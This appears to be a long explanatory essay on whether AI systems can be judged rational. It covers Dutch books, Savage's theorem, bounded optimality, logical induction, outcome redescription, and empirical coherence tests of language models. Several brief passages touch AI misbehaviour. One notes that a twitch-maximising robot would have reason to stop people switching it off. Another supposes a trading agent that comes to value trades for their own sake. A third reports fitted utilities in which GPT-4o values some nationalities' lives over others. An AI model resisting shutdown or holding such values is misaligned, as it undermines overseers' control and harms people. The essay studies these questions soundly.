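On their account, whether a language model is more like the person or the toaster depends on what its internal states are for. A belief is defective if it is false, so someone who falsely believes they are the head chef of a French restaurant has made a mistake, while someone who only imagines it has not. Developers first train a language model to predict text, and if that text repeats a common error, an internal state that helps the model repeat the error is working correctly. Hofweber and his co-authors conclude that a model with only this training has no beliefs, even if its states represent the world. They also see no reason to demand consistency from it, because the text it learns from contains contradictions, unlike the world humans learn from.

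Further training can change this. If developers reward a model for truthful answers, truth becomes part of the purpose of its internal states. Those states can then be beliefs, and the norms of consistency apply to them. Most people use only models that have had some further training. Hofweber and colleagues admit that human raters reward answers they believe to be true, which may connect the model's states too loosely to the truth.

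Their account has the odd consequence that two models could give the same answers to every question while only one of them has beliefs, because of how its developers trained it. Dennett's test would treat the two alike, since the same predictions work for both.

### Five norms

Philosophers who hold that rationality is coherence mostly agree on a core list of norms.

| Norm | What it requires | How the party planner could violate it |
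|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Not believing both a claim and its negation. | It believes that the marquee has arrived and that it hasn't. |
| Probability | Having credences that obey the rules of probability. | It has credence 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain. |
| Updating | After learning something, adopting the credences one already had on the supposition that it was true. | It thought a storm warning would make rain 50% likely, but on hearing one it moves to 60%. |
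| Means to ends | Intending what one believes is necessary for something one intends. | It intends to serve dinner and believes this requires a cook, but doesn't intend to hire one. |
| Enkrasia | Intending to do what one judges one ought to do. | It judges that it ought to book the indoor room, but doesn't intend to. |

Broome applies the two norms about intentions only where the agent believes that the action is up to it.

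The planner that books the lawn violates enkrasia if it has concluded that it ought to book the indoor room. If it never drew that conclusion, it violates another norm, which requires an agent's preferences among actions to follow from its credences and how much it values the outcomes. Decision theorists usually state this norm as maximising expected utility, and here the calculation must use the agent's actual credences.

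### Sure losses from bad credences

The standard argument for the probability norm is the Dutch book, a set of bets that are each fair by the agent's own credences but together guarantee a loss. A planner with credence 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain considers 60 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and for a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't. If a bookmaker sells it both tickets, the planner pays $1.20 and gets back $1, so it loses 20 cents whether or not it rains. If both credences were 0.4, the planner would sell the bookmaker both tickets for 80 cents and have to pay out $1.

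Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti used this kind of argument to defend the probability norm, and David Lewis extended it to updating, as *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) explains. An example in the *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology* (Talbott 2008) shows how Lewis's version works. Applied to the weather, it concerns an agent that has credence 0.2 in a storm warning and credence 0.5 in rain if there is a warning. On hearing a warning, however, it would move to 0.6. The bookmaker arranges three bets, all fair by the agent's credences at the time:

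1. The agent pays 2 cents for a ticket that pays 10 cents if there is a warning.
2. The agent sells, for 50 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if it rains. The sale is void if there is no warning.
3. If there is a warning, the agent buys a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, for 60 cents.

Without a warning, the agent loses the 2 cents it paid for the first ticket. With a warning, it gains 8 cents on that ticket but loses 10 cents by selling a ticket on rain for 50 cents and buying it back for 60. It therefore loses 2 cents in both cases, whether or not it rains.

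Both arguments rely on the theorem that credences are open to a Dutch book if and only if they violate the norm. The theorem is not in dispute, but the arguments also assume that an agent with credence 0.6 will pay 60 cents for the ticket. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* calls this the behavioural interpretation of degrees of belief. A planner that refused all bets would lose nothing, but its credences would be no better. The loss is best understood as a symptom of flawed credences that appears only when the agent acts on them in a particular way.

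The planner that books the lawn doesn't have even this symptom. Its credences in rain and no rain, 0.9 and 0.1, add up to 1, and the prices it will pay for tickets on them, 20 cents and 80 cents, add up to a dollar. A bookmaker who trades with it can't guarantee a profit, although one who agrees with its forecasts can expect to make a lot of money.

### Savage's theorem and what choices leave open

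The price an agent will pay for a bet reveals its credence only if the observer knows how much the agent values the prize. Savage's theorem derives both credences and values from the agent's preferences. It starts with states, which are ways the world might turn out, and outcomes. An act assigns an outcome to each state. For example, booking a lawn for a party leads to a ruined party if it rains and a good one if it doesn't. The agent ranks all possible acts, including odd ones it will never face.

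Savage's axioms require the agent's ranking of acts to be complete and transitive. If two acts have the same outcome in some states, only the other states may affect which act the agent prefers. Changing the size of a prize must not change which event the agent would rather bet on. Other axioms require the agent to rank outcomes the same way in every state and to be able to divide the states finely enough for its beliefs to be measured.

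The derivation starts with the agent's credences. If the agent would rather win $100 on rain than on no rain, it must think rain is more likely. We can measure how likely it thinks rain is by comparing the bet on rain with bets on an urn of 100 balls that it considers equally likely to be drawn. If it is indifferent between winning if it rains and winning if any of 30 chosen balls is drawn, its credence in rain is 0.3. Once every event has a credence, acts become lotteries with known probabilities, and the von Neumann-Morgenstern method supplies the utilities. Savage proved that an agent whose preferences satisfy his axioms maximises expected utility with exactly one set of credences and a utility function that is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

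Elliott (2017) stresses in *A Representation Theorem for Frequently Irrational Agents* that this uniqueness depends on the theorem's assumptions. Savage decides in advance what counts as a state and an outcome for the agent, requires its credences to be probabilities, and gives each outcome the same utility in every state. Without that last restriction, quite different attitudes can explain the same choices.

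A rain ticket pays $10 if it rains and $3 if it is dry, and a sun ticket pays $2 if it rains and $12 if it is dry. One agent thinks rain and dry weather are equally likely and values a dollar at 1 in either case. Another has credence 0.8 in rain, but it values a dollar at 1 in the rain and 4 in dry weather because it likes to spend its money outdoors.

| | Credence 0.5 in rain, a dollar always worth 1 | Credence 0.8 in rain, a dollar worth 4 when dry |
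|---|---|---|
| The rain ticket | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 3 = 6.5 | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 3 × 4 = 10.4 |
| The sun ticket | 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 12 = 7 | 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 × 4 = 11.2 |

Both agents prefer the sun ticket. They will agree about every other ticket of this kind, because the values in the right-hand column are always 1.6 times those in the left. Savage's method would assign both agents a credence of 0.5, which would be wrong for one of them.

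The observer also has to assume a rule by which the agent combines its attitudes. Suppose an agent has credence 0.25 in rain and 0.25 in dry weather, and weights each outcome by the square root of its credence. Both weights are 0.5, so it chooses just like an ordinary agent with credence 0.5 in each. It violates the probability norm, yet no Dutch book works against it. One might reply that 0.25 on this agent's scale just means 0.5. Elliott says that some features of credences are only conventions of measurement, such as running from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 100. It is controversial whether the rule that credences in a claim and its negation add up to 1 is also a convention.

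Even with a rule in place, Savage's method finds an agent's real credences only if the agent uses them when it chooses. The planner that books the lawn doesn't use its real credence in rain, so the method would assign it a credence of 0.2.

### Whether attitudes only summarise choices

A behaviourist would say the method is right. On this view, to have credence 0.2 in rain is to choose as the planner does. Saying "90%" is one more thing it does, perhaps because its developers rewarded it for quoting forecasts. An observer who wants to know where it will hold the next party should use 0.2 and ignore what it says. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian take a similar starting point for AI in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, where they write that what counts in the first instance is what an agent does, "not necessarily what it thinks, or even whether it thinks at all."

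Elliott disagrees with the behaviourist. On his account, credences inform decisions but also respond to perception and reasoning, and a definition based entirely on the choices they lead to leaves out those responses.

A second planner also books the lawn, but only because it misread a forecast and believes the chance of rain is 20%. The two planners have made the same choices so far, but they need different fixes. Correcting the misreading will get the second planner to move the party indoors. The first planner already knows what the forecast says, so repeating the forecast will change nothing, and its developers will have to repair the connection between its beliefs and its decisions.

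The behaviourist can reasonably reply that this is still a difference in choices, namely the ones the planners would make if someone showed them the forecast. With enough hypothetical choices, a behaviourist can probably describe most of what Elliott has in mind. But a tester never sees all those choices, and evidence about a system's beliefs can reveal which repair it needs before anyone tries the wrong one. Testers can use such evidence without settling what beliefs ultimately are.

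### Reasons instead of coherence

Some philosophers accept that attitudes matter but deny that rationality consists in their coherence. In *Why Be Rational?* (2005), Kolodny doubts that anyone has a reason to be coherent as such. If a planner believes both that the marquee has arrived and that it hasn't, the evidence can't adequately support both beliefs. The planner has therefore already made a mistake by holding a belief without sufficient reason, and Kolodny sees no need for a separate norm against holding both.

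Heinzelmann (2024), in *Rationality is not coherence*, argues that an agent sometimes can't satisfy all the norms at once. Besides enkrasia, many accounts include a norm that agents keep their intentions over time, other things being equal. Suppose the planner intends to hold the party on Saturday, then comes to judge that it ought to hold it on Sunday. Enkrasia requires it to intend Sunday, while the other norm favours keeping Saturday, and it can't do both. Heinzelmann contends that the two norms can conflict even with the qualification "other things being equal", which a defender might say no longer holds once the agent has changed its mind. She concludes that rationality is better understood as responding to the reasons one has.

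A defender of coherence could drop the norm about keeping intentions and retain the other five, so the conflict between coherence and responding to reasons isn't fatal. A harder problem is that a coherent agent can be absurdly wrong. A planner that starts with credence 0 in rain will stay at 0 whatever it sees, because the updating norm never raises a credence from 0. It can satisfy all five norms while guests stand in a downpour, but a requirement to respond to reasons rules it out.

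But it is much harder to check whether a system responds to its reasons than whether it is coherent. A tester can spot a contradiction without knowing which of the two beliefs is true. To judge whether a system has responded properly to its evidence, the tester needs to know what the evidence supports, and people may use AI systems for questions where they don't know this. Even if Kolodny and Heinzelmann are right about what rationality is, incoherence remains a useful sign that a system has made a mistake somewhere.

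### What reasoning can repair

Broome also asks whether agents can become rational by reasoning. He understands reasoning as a conscious process that starts from the agent's existing attitudes and adds a new one. Someone who intends to swim and believes that swimming requires undressing can reason her way to an intention to undress. Dietrich and colleagues prove which requirements of rationality an agent can meet through this process.

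Reasoning works well for any requirement of the form "if you have these attitudes, have that one too". This covers enkrasia, intending the means to your ends, and transitivity. Reasoning can't remove a contradiction, because it only adds attitudes. An agent that believes a claim and its negation can conclude that it ought to give one of them up, but some other process has to remove the belief.

Reasoning in Broome's sense also can't make an agent's preferences complete, because it can't start from the absence of a preference. A blanket rule such as "always prefer A to B" would fill the gap, but if the agent already prefers B to C and C to A, the rule gives it circular preferences. Dietrich and his co-authors suggest that one might therefore doubt whether rationality requires agents to rank every pair of options. This reason to question the completeness axiom doesn't depend on money pumps.

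They don't recommend dropping every requirement of this kind. In an old philosophical story, an ass stands midway between two identical bales of hay and starves because it can't pick one. A rational ass must form some intention. Broome thinks the ass can reason its way to an intention to eat from either bale and is free to choose which. Dietrich and his co-authors reply that nothing in such reasoning stops it from forming both intentions at once.

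These limits depend on Broome's view of conscious human reasoning. A program can easily delete an entry from a list of beliefs or check whether one is missing. If reasoning can include these operations, the negative results no longer hold. For software, the more serious obstacle is the amount of computation required.

### Beliefs that need too much computation

The textbook chapter *Bounded Rationality* describes a hypothetical offer of £100 for naming the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds. The answer, 181 and 457, follows from arithmetic that most people are sure of, so by the rules of probability they should be nearly certain of it, but hardly anyone is. An agent with views on 50 independent yes-or-no questions may also need to store a separate credence for each combination of answers, of which there are more than a thousand trillion. Programmers can reduce this number by assuming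 that many of the questions have no direct bearing on each other, but they often still have to approximate.

Part of this charge rests on a misunderstanding, because an agent can maximise expected utility without calculating it. For example, someone who brushes her teeth every morning out of habit may well be maximising expected utility. This reply is less helpful for beliefs, because an agent can't rely on habit to know the factors of a number it has never seen.

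Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed a weaker norm for such beliefs in *Logical Induction* (2016). They replaced the clever bookmaker of the Dutch book argument with traders who also have limited computing power, and gave them unlimited time. Their criterion works as follows:

1. Each day, the agent sets a price between $0 and $1 for a share in each mathematical claim. A share pays $1 if the claim is true, and the price is the agent's credence.
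2. A separate program keeps proving theorems and adds them to a public list.
3. Traders buy and sell shares at the agent's prices. A trader is any program that works out its daily orders reasonably fast, which means that the time it needs on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Its orders have to change smoothly as prices change.
4. To value a trader's position, consider every way of labelling the claims true or false that is logically compatible with the list so far. The trader exploits the agent if its possible losses never exceed some fixed sum while its possible gains grow without limit.

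An agent satisfies the criterion if no trader exploits it. Suppose the agent assigns a credence of 0.6 to both a claim and its negation. A trader can sell it one share in each for a total of $1.20 and will owe only $1, a profit of 20 cents. If the agent made this mistake with a new claim every day forever, the trader's gains would have no limit and the agent would fail. If it stopped after 1,000 days, the trader would gain $200 and the agent could still pass. The criterion therefore allows contradictions on any given day, but not an endless series that a reasonably fast program could profit from.

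Garrabrant and his co-authors proved that an algorithm can satisfy the criterion. Their algorithm goes through a list of all the traders, limits what each can lose, and combines them into one large trader, giving less weight to those further down the list. Each day it looks for prices at which this combined trader can make almost no profit. If the trader would buy a claim at every price below $1, the algorithm sets the price at $1, where a share can't gain value. If the trader would sell at every price above $0, the algorithm sets the price at $0. Otherwise, because the trader's orders change smoothly with the price, there is a price in between at which it neither buys nor sells. A fixed-point theorem extends this to many claims at once.

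The algorithm's credences converge over time, and in the limit they obey the rules of probability. If a fast program generates a series of provable claims, the algorithm's credences in them approach 1, even if the proofs take far longer to find. For remote digits of π that no fast method can predict, its credence that a given digit is a 7 approaches 10%.

All of these guarantees apply only in the long run and set no deadline for correcting a particular mistake. The algorithm is also far too slow for practical use. It shows that an agent with finite computing power can satisfy a meaningful norm for mathematical beliefs, but a tester with a week to examine an AI system couldn't use the criterion to pass or fail it.

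### The best program for the machine

Russell and Subramanian respond to limited computation by judging the agent's program instead of its individual decisions. A perfectly rational chess player always makes the move with the highest expected utility, but no computer can find that move in time. A program that searches every line of play to the end would eventually find it, but will lose on the clock because the search takes perhaps 10⁵⁰ times too long. Requiring the program to make the best use of its thinking time at each move doesn't help, because working out the best use takes time too.

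Their alternative, bounded optimality, starts from a particular machine, M. Only some programs can run on it. Each program l, running on M in a set of environments E, produces a series of actions, and the actions have results. The designer scores the results with a utility function, and V(l, M, E) is the program's average score. The time that the program spends thinking affects the score, since the world carries on in the meantime. A bounded-optimal program is one with the highest score that any program for that machine can achieve:

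l* = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l that run on M.

A machine with eight megabytes of memory can hold only finitely many programs, so at least one of them must be the best at tournament chess. It is therefore always possible to meet the standard, though finding such a program may be extremely hard.

A simpler case shows how such a program can differ from an ideal reasoner. An automatic mail sorter has to choose a bin for each letter before the next one arrives. The next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next ten seconds. The sorter has three methods for reading an address. The fast one takes 2 seconds and yields an average score of 0.2, the medium one takes 5 seconds and yields 0.5, and the slow one takes 7 seconds and yields 0.7. When the next letter arrives, the sorter uses the best answer it has finished, and scores zero if it has none.

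| Program | Calculation | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Slow method only | 0.3 × 0.7 | 0.21 |
| Fast, then slow | 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.7 | 0.21 |
| Medium method only | 0.5 × 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Fast, then medium, then slow | 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 | 0.25 |

No other order scores more than 0.25. The most accurate method is a poor choice on its own, because seven times out of ten the next letter arrives before it finishes. If the sorter always had exactly 6 seconds, the best program would be the medium method alone.

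Bounded optimality doesn't require the sorter to have beliefs or preferences. The utility function belongs to the designer, so this is a version of the deflationary notion of rationality with a limit on computing power. A bounded-optimal program that does have beliefs may hold contradictory ones if removing the contradictions would take more time than it was worth. Even the party planner that believes there is a 90% chance of rain but acts as if the chance were 20% could be bounded-optimal. If the forecasts it relies on were so poor that 20% was usually closer to the truth, and no program on the same machine could predict the weather better, its designer would have no reason to replace it, even though it would be acting against its own beliefs.

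## How the description of outcomes changes what the axioms forbid

The axioms apply to outcomes, and the description of an outcome has to include everything the agent cares about. Two testers who disagree about what an agent cares about can therefore disagree about whether the same choices violate an axiom. This makes a choice-based standard's advantage over an attitude-based one smaller than it looks. A tester can record an agent's choices without finding out what the agent believes or intends, but has to know what the agent cares about to check those choices against the axioms.

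### Maurice's holidays

John Broome illustrated this problem in 1991 with a traveller called Maurice. Mamou (2018) examines the case in detail in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*. If Maurice can either visit Rome or stay at home, he stays at home. If he can visit Rome or go mountaineering, he visits Rome. If he can go mountaineering or stay at home, he goes mountaineering, so his preferences appear to be circular.

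Maurice denies this. Staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering would make him look like a coward, but there is nothing cowardly about staying at home when the alternative was Rome. He therefore counts home as two outcomes and ranks his options like this:

home, having refused Rome ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home, having refused the mountains.

All three choices follow from this ranking, and it contains no cycle.

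Redescribing the outcomes looks quite reasonable in other examples. The economist Amartya Sen imagined a guest who chooses between two pieces of fruit and leaves the other for the host. The guest takes a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but takes the small apple over the big one to be polite. These choices seem irrational only if the description of the outcomes leaves out good manners.

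A person can care about which options he refused without his preferences forming an apparent cycle. Suppose home is worth 5 to Maurice if he refused Rome and 4 if he refused the mountains, while Rome is worth 3 and mountaineering 2. Maurice would then stay home whenever he could. Handfield, in *Essentially Comparative Value does not Threaten Transitivity*, argues that letting an option's value depend on the alternatives is at most necessary for a failure of transitivity, not sufficient.

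The problem with Maurice's defence is that any agent can use it. Suppose an agent chooses between A and B, between B and C, and between C and A. If "A, having refused B" and "A, having refused C" are different outcomes, and likewise for B and C, there are six outcomes instead of three, and each appears in only one of the choices. Some ranking without cycles then fits whatever the agent chooses, so transitivity forbids no pattern of choices. Mamou calls this the emptiness problem. Similar splitting makes Allais's choices consistent with the axioms, if winning nothing after turning down a sure million is a different outcome from winning nothing with a ticket that would probably have lost anyway.

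Maurice's new ranking could still be circular, but nobody could ever tell from his choices. Someone would have to offer him a choice between mountaineering and "home, having refused Rome". Nobody can offer that choice, because when mountaineering is available, staying at home means refusing it.

### A utility function for any behaviour

The AI researcher Rohin Shah extends the point from single choices to everything an agent does. In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (Shah 2018), the outcomes are whole histories, which include the agent's own actions. Let h be everything that has happened so far and a be the agent's next action. Then define

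U(h, a) = 1 if the agent's policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a utility function assigns 1 to every step at which the agent follows its policy, and less to any step at which it does not. The agent then maximises this function, whatever its policy is.

One of Shah's examples is a robot that constantly twitches. Suppose its program makes it twitch left, then right, then right again over three seconds, regardless of what happens around it. A charger and a $100 note are within reach.

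| What the robot could do | Utility |
|---|---|
| Twitch left, right, right | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 |
| Twitch left, right, left | 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 |
| Twitch left, pick up the note, twitch right | 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 |
| Plug itself in and stay still | 0 |

The robot does the one thing that scores 3. It scores 3 however chance events turn out, so it also maximises expected utility and can be represented as satisfying all four axioms. The formula needs a small repair if the robot could run for longer by departing from its program. For example, if plugging itself in gave it ten more seconds of scheduled twitching, it could score higher by doing so. Scoring every step after its first departure as 0 prevents this.

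The constructed utility function is very different from one that counts twitches. A robot that maximised its number of twitches would have a reason to charge its battery and stop people from switching it off. The robot that simply twitches ignores the charger, and if it breaks down in the fourth second, the constructed function can give that history the highest utility. Both robots maximise expected utility, but only the one that maximises twitches resembles the systems that writers on AI safety worry about.

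Shah concludes that we can't infer that an AI system pursues goals just because it is intelligent and coherent. A robot might satisfy the axioms even if it contained an excellent model of the world that had no effect on its movements. Shah agrees that nobody would build such a robot, but that is a fact about the people who build machines and doesn't follow from the axioms. Shah would expect a system with an explicit utility function to behave in a goal-directed way most of the time, because a function that someone can write down has to be fairly simple.

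Shah also doubts that the robot has preferences in the ordinary sense. One could define them as what the robot would choose given plenty of time to think, but it is hard to make this definition cover AI systems without also covering thermostats and rocks.

The axioms still forbid some preferences when outcomes are histories. A complete list of an agent's preferences between histories, and between lotteries over them, could violate the axioms by containing a cycle or a pair of choices like Allais's. But only one history ever happens, so the agent's behaviour doesn't reveal the complete list.

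### Snapshots instead of histories

One way to restore the axioms' content is to rule out histories as outcomes and let the agent care only about the state of the world at a particular time. The AI researcher Richard Ngo considers this in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (Ngo 2019). He uses Omohundro's example of an agent going in circles between San Francisco, San Jose and Berkeley, and has it pay $50 for each leg. If outcomes are histories, the agent may like round trips, but if they are states at a particular time, it has paid $150 to return to a city where it could have stayed for free.

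One problem Ngo finds with describing outcomes as snapshots is that it excludes some sensible goals, such as writing a book that at least one person will read every year for a thousand years. No snapshot shows whether the author has succeeded, because records of earlier readers may have disappeared or been forged. Shah suggested a similar case to Ngo, in which a musician wants to play a whole piece and would not be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing they had played the rest.

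The other problem is that nobody returns to exactly the same snapshot. The traveller is older and remembers the journey, so if every detail counts, snapshots don't contain a cycle either. In everyday life people ignore most details. If someone refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later, an observer will probably call this inconsistent, although the second ice cream comes with a memory of refusing the first. No theorem requires an AI system to ignore the same details as the observer.

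Ngo recommends that we stop using formal coherence to predict behaviour and instead ask how goal-directed a system is, even though the answer is partly subjective. He later added that he was no longer confident his two definitions were useful but stood by the broad argument. That argument shows that someone has to decide which details to ignore, because the axioms don't specify which, and it doesn't depend on treating every snapshot as unique.

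### Splitting outcomes only for a good reason

Broome thinks rationality limits how finely an agent may divide its outcomes. According to Mamou, Broome offers two ways to set this limit. The principle of individuation counts two outcomes as distinct only if they differ in a way that could lead a rational agent to prefer one to the other. The rational requirement of indifference allows any division, but requires the agent to rank two outcomes equally unless some difference between them makes a preference rational.

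Suppose it is not rational for Maurice to care about looking like a coward. Under the principle of individuation, home is a single outcome again, so his preferences are circular. Under the requirement of indifference, he must rank the two versions of home as equal, which also completes the circle:

home, having refused Rome ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home, having refused the mountains ∼ home, having refused Rome.

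If it is rational for him to care, he has done nothing wrong.

Both rules conflict with the view that decision theorists usually follow, a moderate version of David Hume's, on which any single preference is permissible as long as it is consistent with the agent's others. Hume's own example of a permissible preference was preferring the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger. Under Broome's rules, some preferences are irrational on their own. He argues that a moderate Humean who rejects such rules must accept that transitivity places no limits on the choices people can actually make.

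Mamou denies that the Humean is trapped. On his account, decision theory assumes that the description of a problem captures what is relevant to the agent, and provides no test of whether that description is legitimate. This suggests that a tester should divide home into two outcomes if Maurice cares about cowardice, whether or not he ought to. The Humean then doesn't have to judge Maurice's values, but does have to rely on a fact about his attitudes.

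Dreier (1996), in *Rational preference*, would establish that fact by asking Maurice whether he cares about what refusing the mountains for home would mean. If he never noticed the cycle, or noticed it and has no such concern, his preferences are irrational. If he does have the concern, he will prefer "home, having refused Rome" to mountaineering, although nobody can offer him that choice.

Mamou objects to Dreier's test with the example of a second traveller, Mauricette, who makes the same three choices as Maurice for a different reason. She loves Rome, but being there makes her homesick if she could have stayed at home, so for her Rome counts as two outcomes. She always prefers the mountains to home, so she fails the test even though her reason is as good as Maurice's. Dreier could extend the test to every option, but the agent would then have to consider many impossible comparisons before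 anyone accepted its explanation of its choices. Filipović, in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, criticises the whole strategy of protecting the axioms from counterexamples by redescribing outcomes. Without that strategy, either Maurice is irrational or transitivity has exceptions.

A tester can check the consequences of Maurice's explanation without asking about impossible comparisons. Suppose he holds a ticket to Rome and knows that a dealer will offer three swaps for a cent each: Rome for home, home for mountaineering, and mountaineering for Rome. An agent with circular preferences that reasons backwards from the last swap takes the first one and stays at home. Maurice refuses the first swap, because staying at home after turning down mountaineering is the outcome he likes least, and making all three swaps would only return him to Rome three cents poorer.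 The two agents make the same choices between pairs of options but respond differently to the dealer.

This test works only if the tester fixes the description of outcomes in advance. Otherwise, the tester can invent a new distinction after each choice, and even an agent with circular preferences will count as consistent.

### Counting only simple things

Economists and AI researchers often avoid these questions by assuming that an agent cares about a few simple things, such as money or the goods it holds at the end. Yudkowsky's argument about Alice, who lost three apples by trading at inconsistent rates, works because in the example she cares only about fruit. If she also enjoyed haggling, the trades might be worth the lost apples to her.

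Restricting what counts as part of an outcome can let the axioms rule out some behaviour. If a robot's outcomes consist only of its money and battery charge, twitching left, right, right has the same outcome as twitching left, left, right. No utility function over those outcomes can favour one sequence over the other, so Shah's construction fails. But the tester also has to assume that the robot wants more of something, because any behaviour, including leaving a $100 note on the floor, maximises a function that gives every outcome the same utility.

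The way developers train AI systems partly supports the assumption. They mostly reward results, and seldom an exact sequence of movements. A system that wasted time going in circles would usually earn less reward, so training would tend to remove the habit. In her reply to Shah, *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace 2021), Grace also argues that coherence arguments may discourage behaviour that they don't strictly exclude. Both points make the twitching robot an unlikely product of AI research. But they rely on facts about training and about what systems want to begin with, so they support Shah's claim that the axioms aren't enough on their own.

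### Whether the three cents were a loss

Each of these descriptions leads to a different judgment of the agent that swapped A for C, C for B and B for A, paying a cent each time.

| What counts as an outcome | Did the agent lose anything? |
|---|---|
| The item and the money it ends up with | Yes. It has A again and three cents less. |
| The whole history | Perhaps not. It may prefer a history with three swaps to one with none. |
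| Only differences that it is rational to care about | Yes, unless there is a good reason to value the swaps. |
| Any difference that matters to this agent | Yes, unless it values the swaps enough to pay for them. |

If A, B and C are cities, it is normal to pay to visit two of them and come back. If they are three shares in the same portfolio, it is hard to see what anyone would gain from the swaps. But suppose developers rewarded a trading agent for the number of trades it completed, and it came to value trades for their own sake. It would then have paid three cents for three trades that were worth more than that to it.

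Broome could say that it is irrational to value trades for their own sake. The agent would then fail by a standard it doesn't share, but the money pump was supposed to show that an agent is irrational by its own preferences. A tester who counts only shares and cents would also find a loss, but it might be the owner's loss and not the agent's. The owner has good reason to be annoyed whether the agent has circular preferences or just likes trading, but the repairs are different. An agent with circular preferences needs a consistent ranking of the shares, while one that likes trading already has a consistent goal, which its developers need to change.

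A tester who infers from the agent's choices that it is incoherent therefore has to assume that the agent cares about the shares and the money, doesn't value the swaps themselves, and kept the same concerns throughout. Ngo points out that no coherence theorem requires an agent to keep one utility function over time, so three choices on three different days could come from three consistent rankings.

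Researchers who study people make similar assumptions. Dietrich and colleagues describe experiments in which a person chooses differently between what seem to be the same two options when the context changes. Behavioural scientists often explain such reversals as errors of reasoning, and some use this explanation to justify policies that steer people's choices. The explanation is right only if the difference in context doesn't matter to the person.

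These are all assumptions about attitudes, but they are weaker than those an attitude-based standard requires, because the tester doesn't need to know whether the agent's beliefs are consistent or whether it intends to do what it thinks it ought to do. With people, the assumptions are often safe. The philosopher Philip Pettit argued in 1991 that decision theory has to take its account of which outcomes are the same from our ordinary understanding of what motivates people. Mamou finds this unconvincing as a general solution, but Pettit's view explains why nobody needs a theory to see that Sen's guest is being polite. A tester has much less of this understanding to draw on when the agent is an AI system that may have learned to value the number of trades it makes.

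## Whether language models' choices satisfy the axioms

Language models are in some ways easier to test than people. A tester can ask a model the same question thousands of times, start a new conversation each time so that earlier answers don't influence later ones, and often read off the exact probability of each answer. Researchers have tested most of the axioms this way. Their results disagree, partly because they tested different models and scored the same axiom differently.

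### One test for each axiom

Tak and colleagues wrote questions for all four axioms. The model had to answer A, B or "Indifferent".

| Axiom | What the model chooses between | How it passes |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Two options, such as $100 today and $105 tomorrow, in both orders | It gives the same answer both times and never calls the options incomparable. |
| Transitivity | Each pair from a set of three, such as telling a lie that saves a life, staying silent and letting someone die, and telling the truth and causing a death | Its three answers don't form a cycle. |
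| Continuity | $20 for sure, or a lottery between $30 and $10 in which the chance of $30 rises from 0% to 100% in steps of 5% | It switches to the lottery once and never switches back. |
| Substitution | Two options, and then the same two options each mixed with a third | It prefers the same one both times. |

Large and small models from several families satisfied the axioms more often when they wrote out their reasoning before answering. Tak and colleagues conclude that models without reasoning often fail even basic requirements. In the rest of their work, they estimated preferences using only Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model.

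However, the continuity test can't detect a violation of continuity. The driver who won't risk a child's life to save a minute would refuse the lottery at every step up to 95% and accept it at 100%, when the risk is gone. He would pass because he switches only once. Poole and Mackworth proved that any agent that satisfies completeness, transitivity and monotonicity switches only once. A model that switches back and forth has violated one of those conditions, so the test is a reasonable check on them.

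The sample question for substitution is also easy to pass. It offers a 67% chance of $30 or a 67% chance of $20, with $10 otherwise in both cases. Anyone who likes money, including Buchak's cautious agent, prefers $30 to $20 and the first lottery to the second. A tester would need options like Allais's to detect that agent's violation of the axiom.

In both tests, the prompt tells the model to maximise its monetary gain. Tak and colleagues included this instruction because the tests work only if the tester knows how the model ranks the prizes. But the instruction makes the questions more like arithmetic problems, which reasoning helps models solve. A model can pass by comparing averages, whatever it would choose without the instruction. The questions about completeness and transitivity often leave the goal open, so they are better evidence of how the model itself ranks the options.

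### Fitting a utility scale to many choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for a single scale that could explain a model's choices. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they preferred, allowing only A or B as an answer. The researchers asked each question several times, with the outcomes in both orders, and recorded how often the model chose each one.

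They then assumed that the utility of an outcome varies from one answer to the next and follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability that the model chooses x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below z. If the means differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model chooses the better outcome 84% of the time.

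These utilities were better at predicting held-back choices for more capable models. In the largest models, three outcomes picked at random formed a cycle less than 1% of the time, whereas a model that answered randomly would produce one 25% of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues also offered models lotteries, such as a coin toss for $100. They estimated each lottery's utility from the model's choices, as they did for other outcomes, and compared it with the average utility of the prizes. The gap was smaller in larger models. This tests expected utility better than Tak's questions do because the model isn't told what to value. But the average error across many lotteries doesn't show whether a model makes Allais's choices.

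When a large model was asked open questions, such as which painting it would save from a museum fire, it named the option with the highest fitted utility a little over 60% of the time. The fitted utilities therefore predict many, but far from all, of these models' answers outside the A-or-B format.

Some of the fitted utilities were disturbing. Those of OpenAI's GPT-4o implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

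*Utility Engineering* tested models' stated preferences between described states of the world. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) studied how a wider range of models chose between real tasks, and also found that more capable models were more coherent.

### Making one option gradually better

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) doubt that coherence rises with scale. They took statements from Mazeika's list and had the model Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each. One of the resulting seven-step series might run from a poor generator to an excellent one. People and another model checked the series, and 100 remained.

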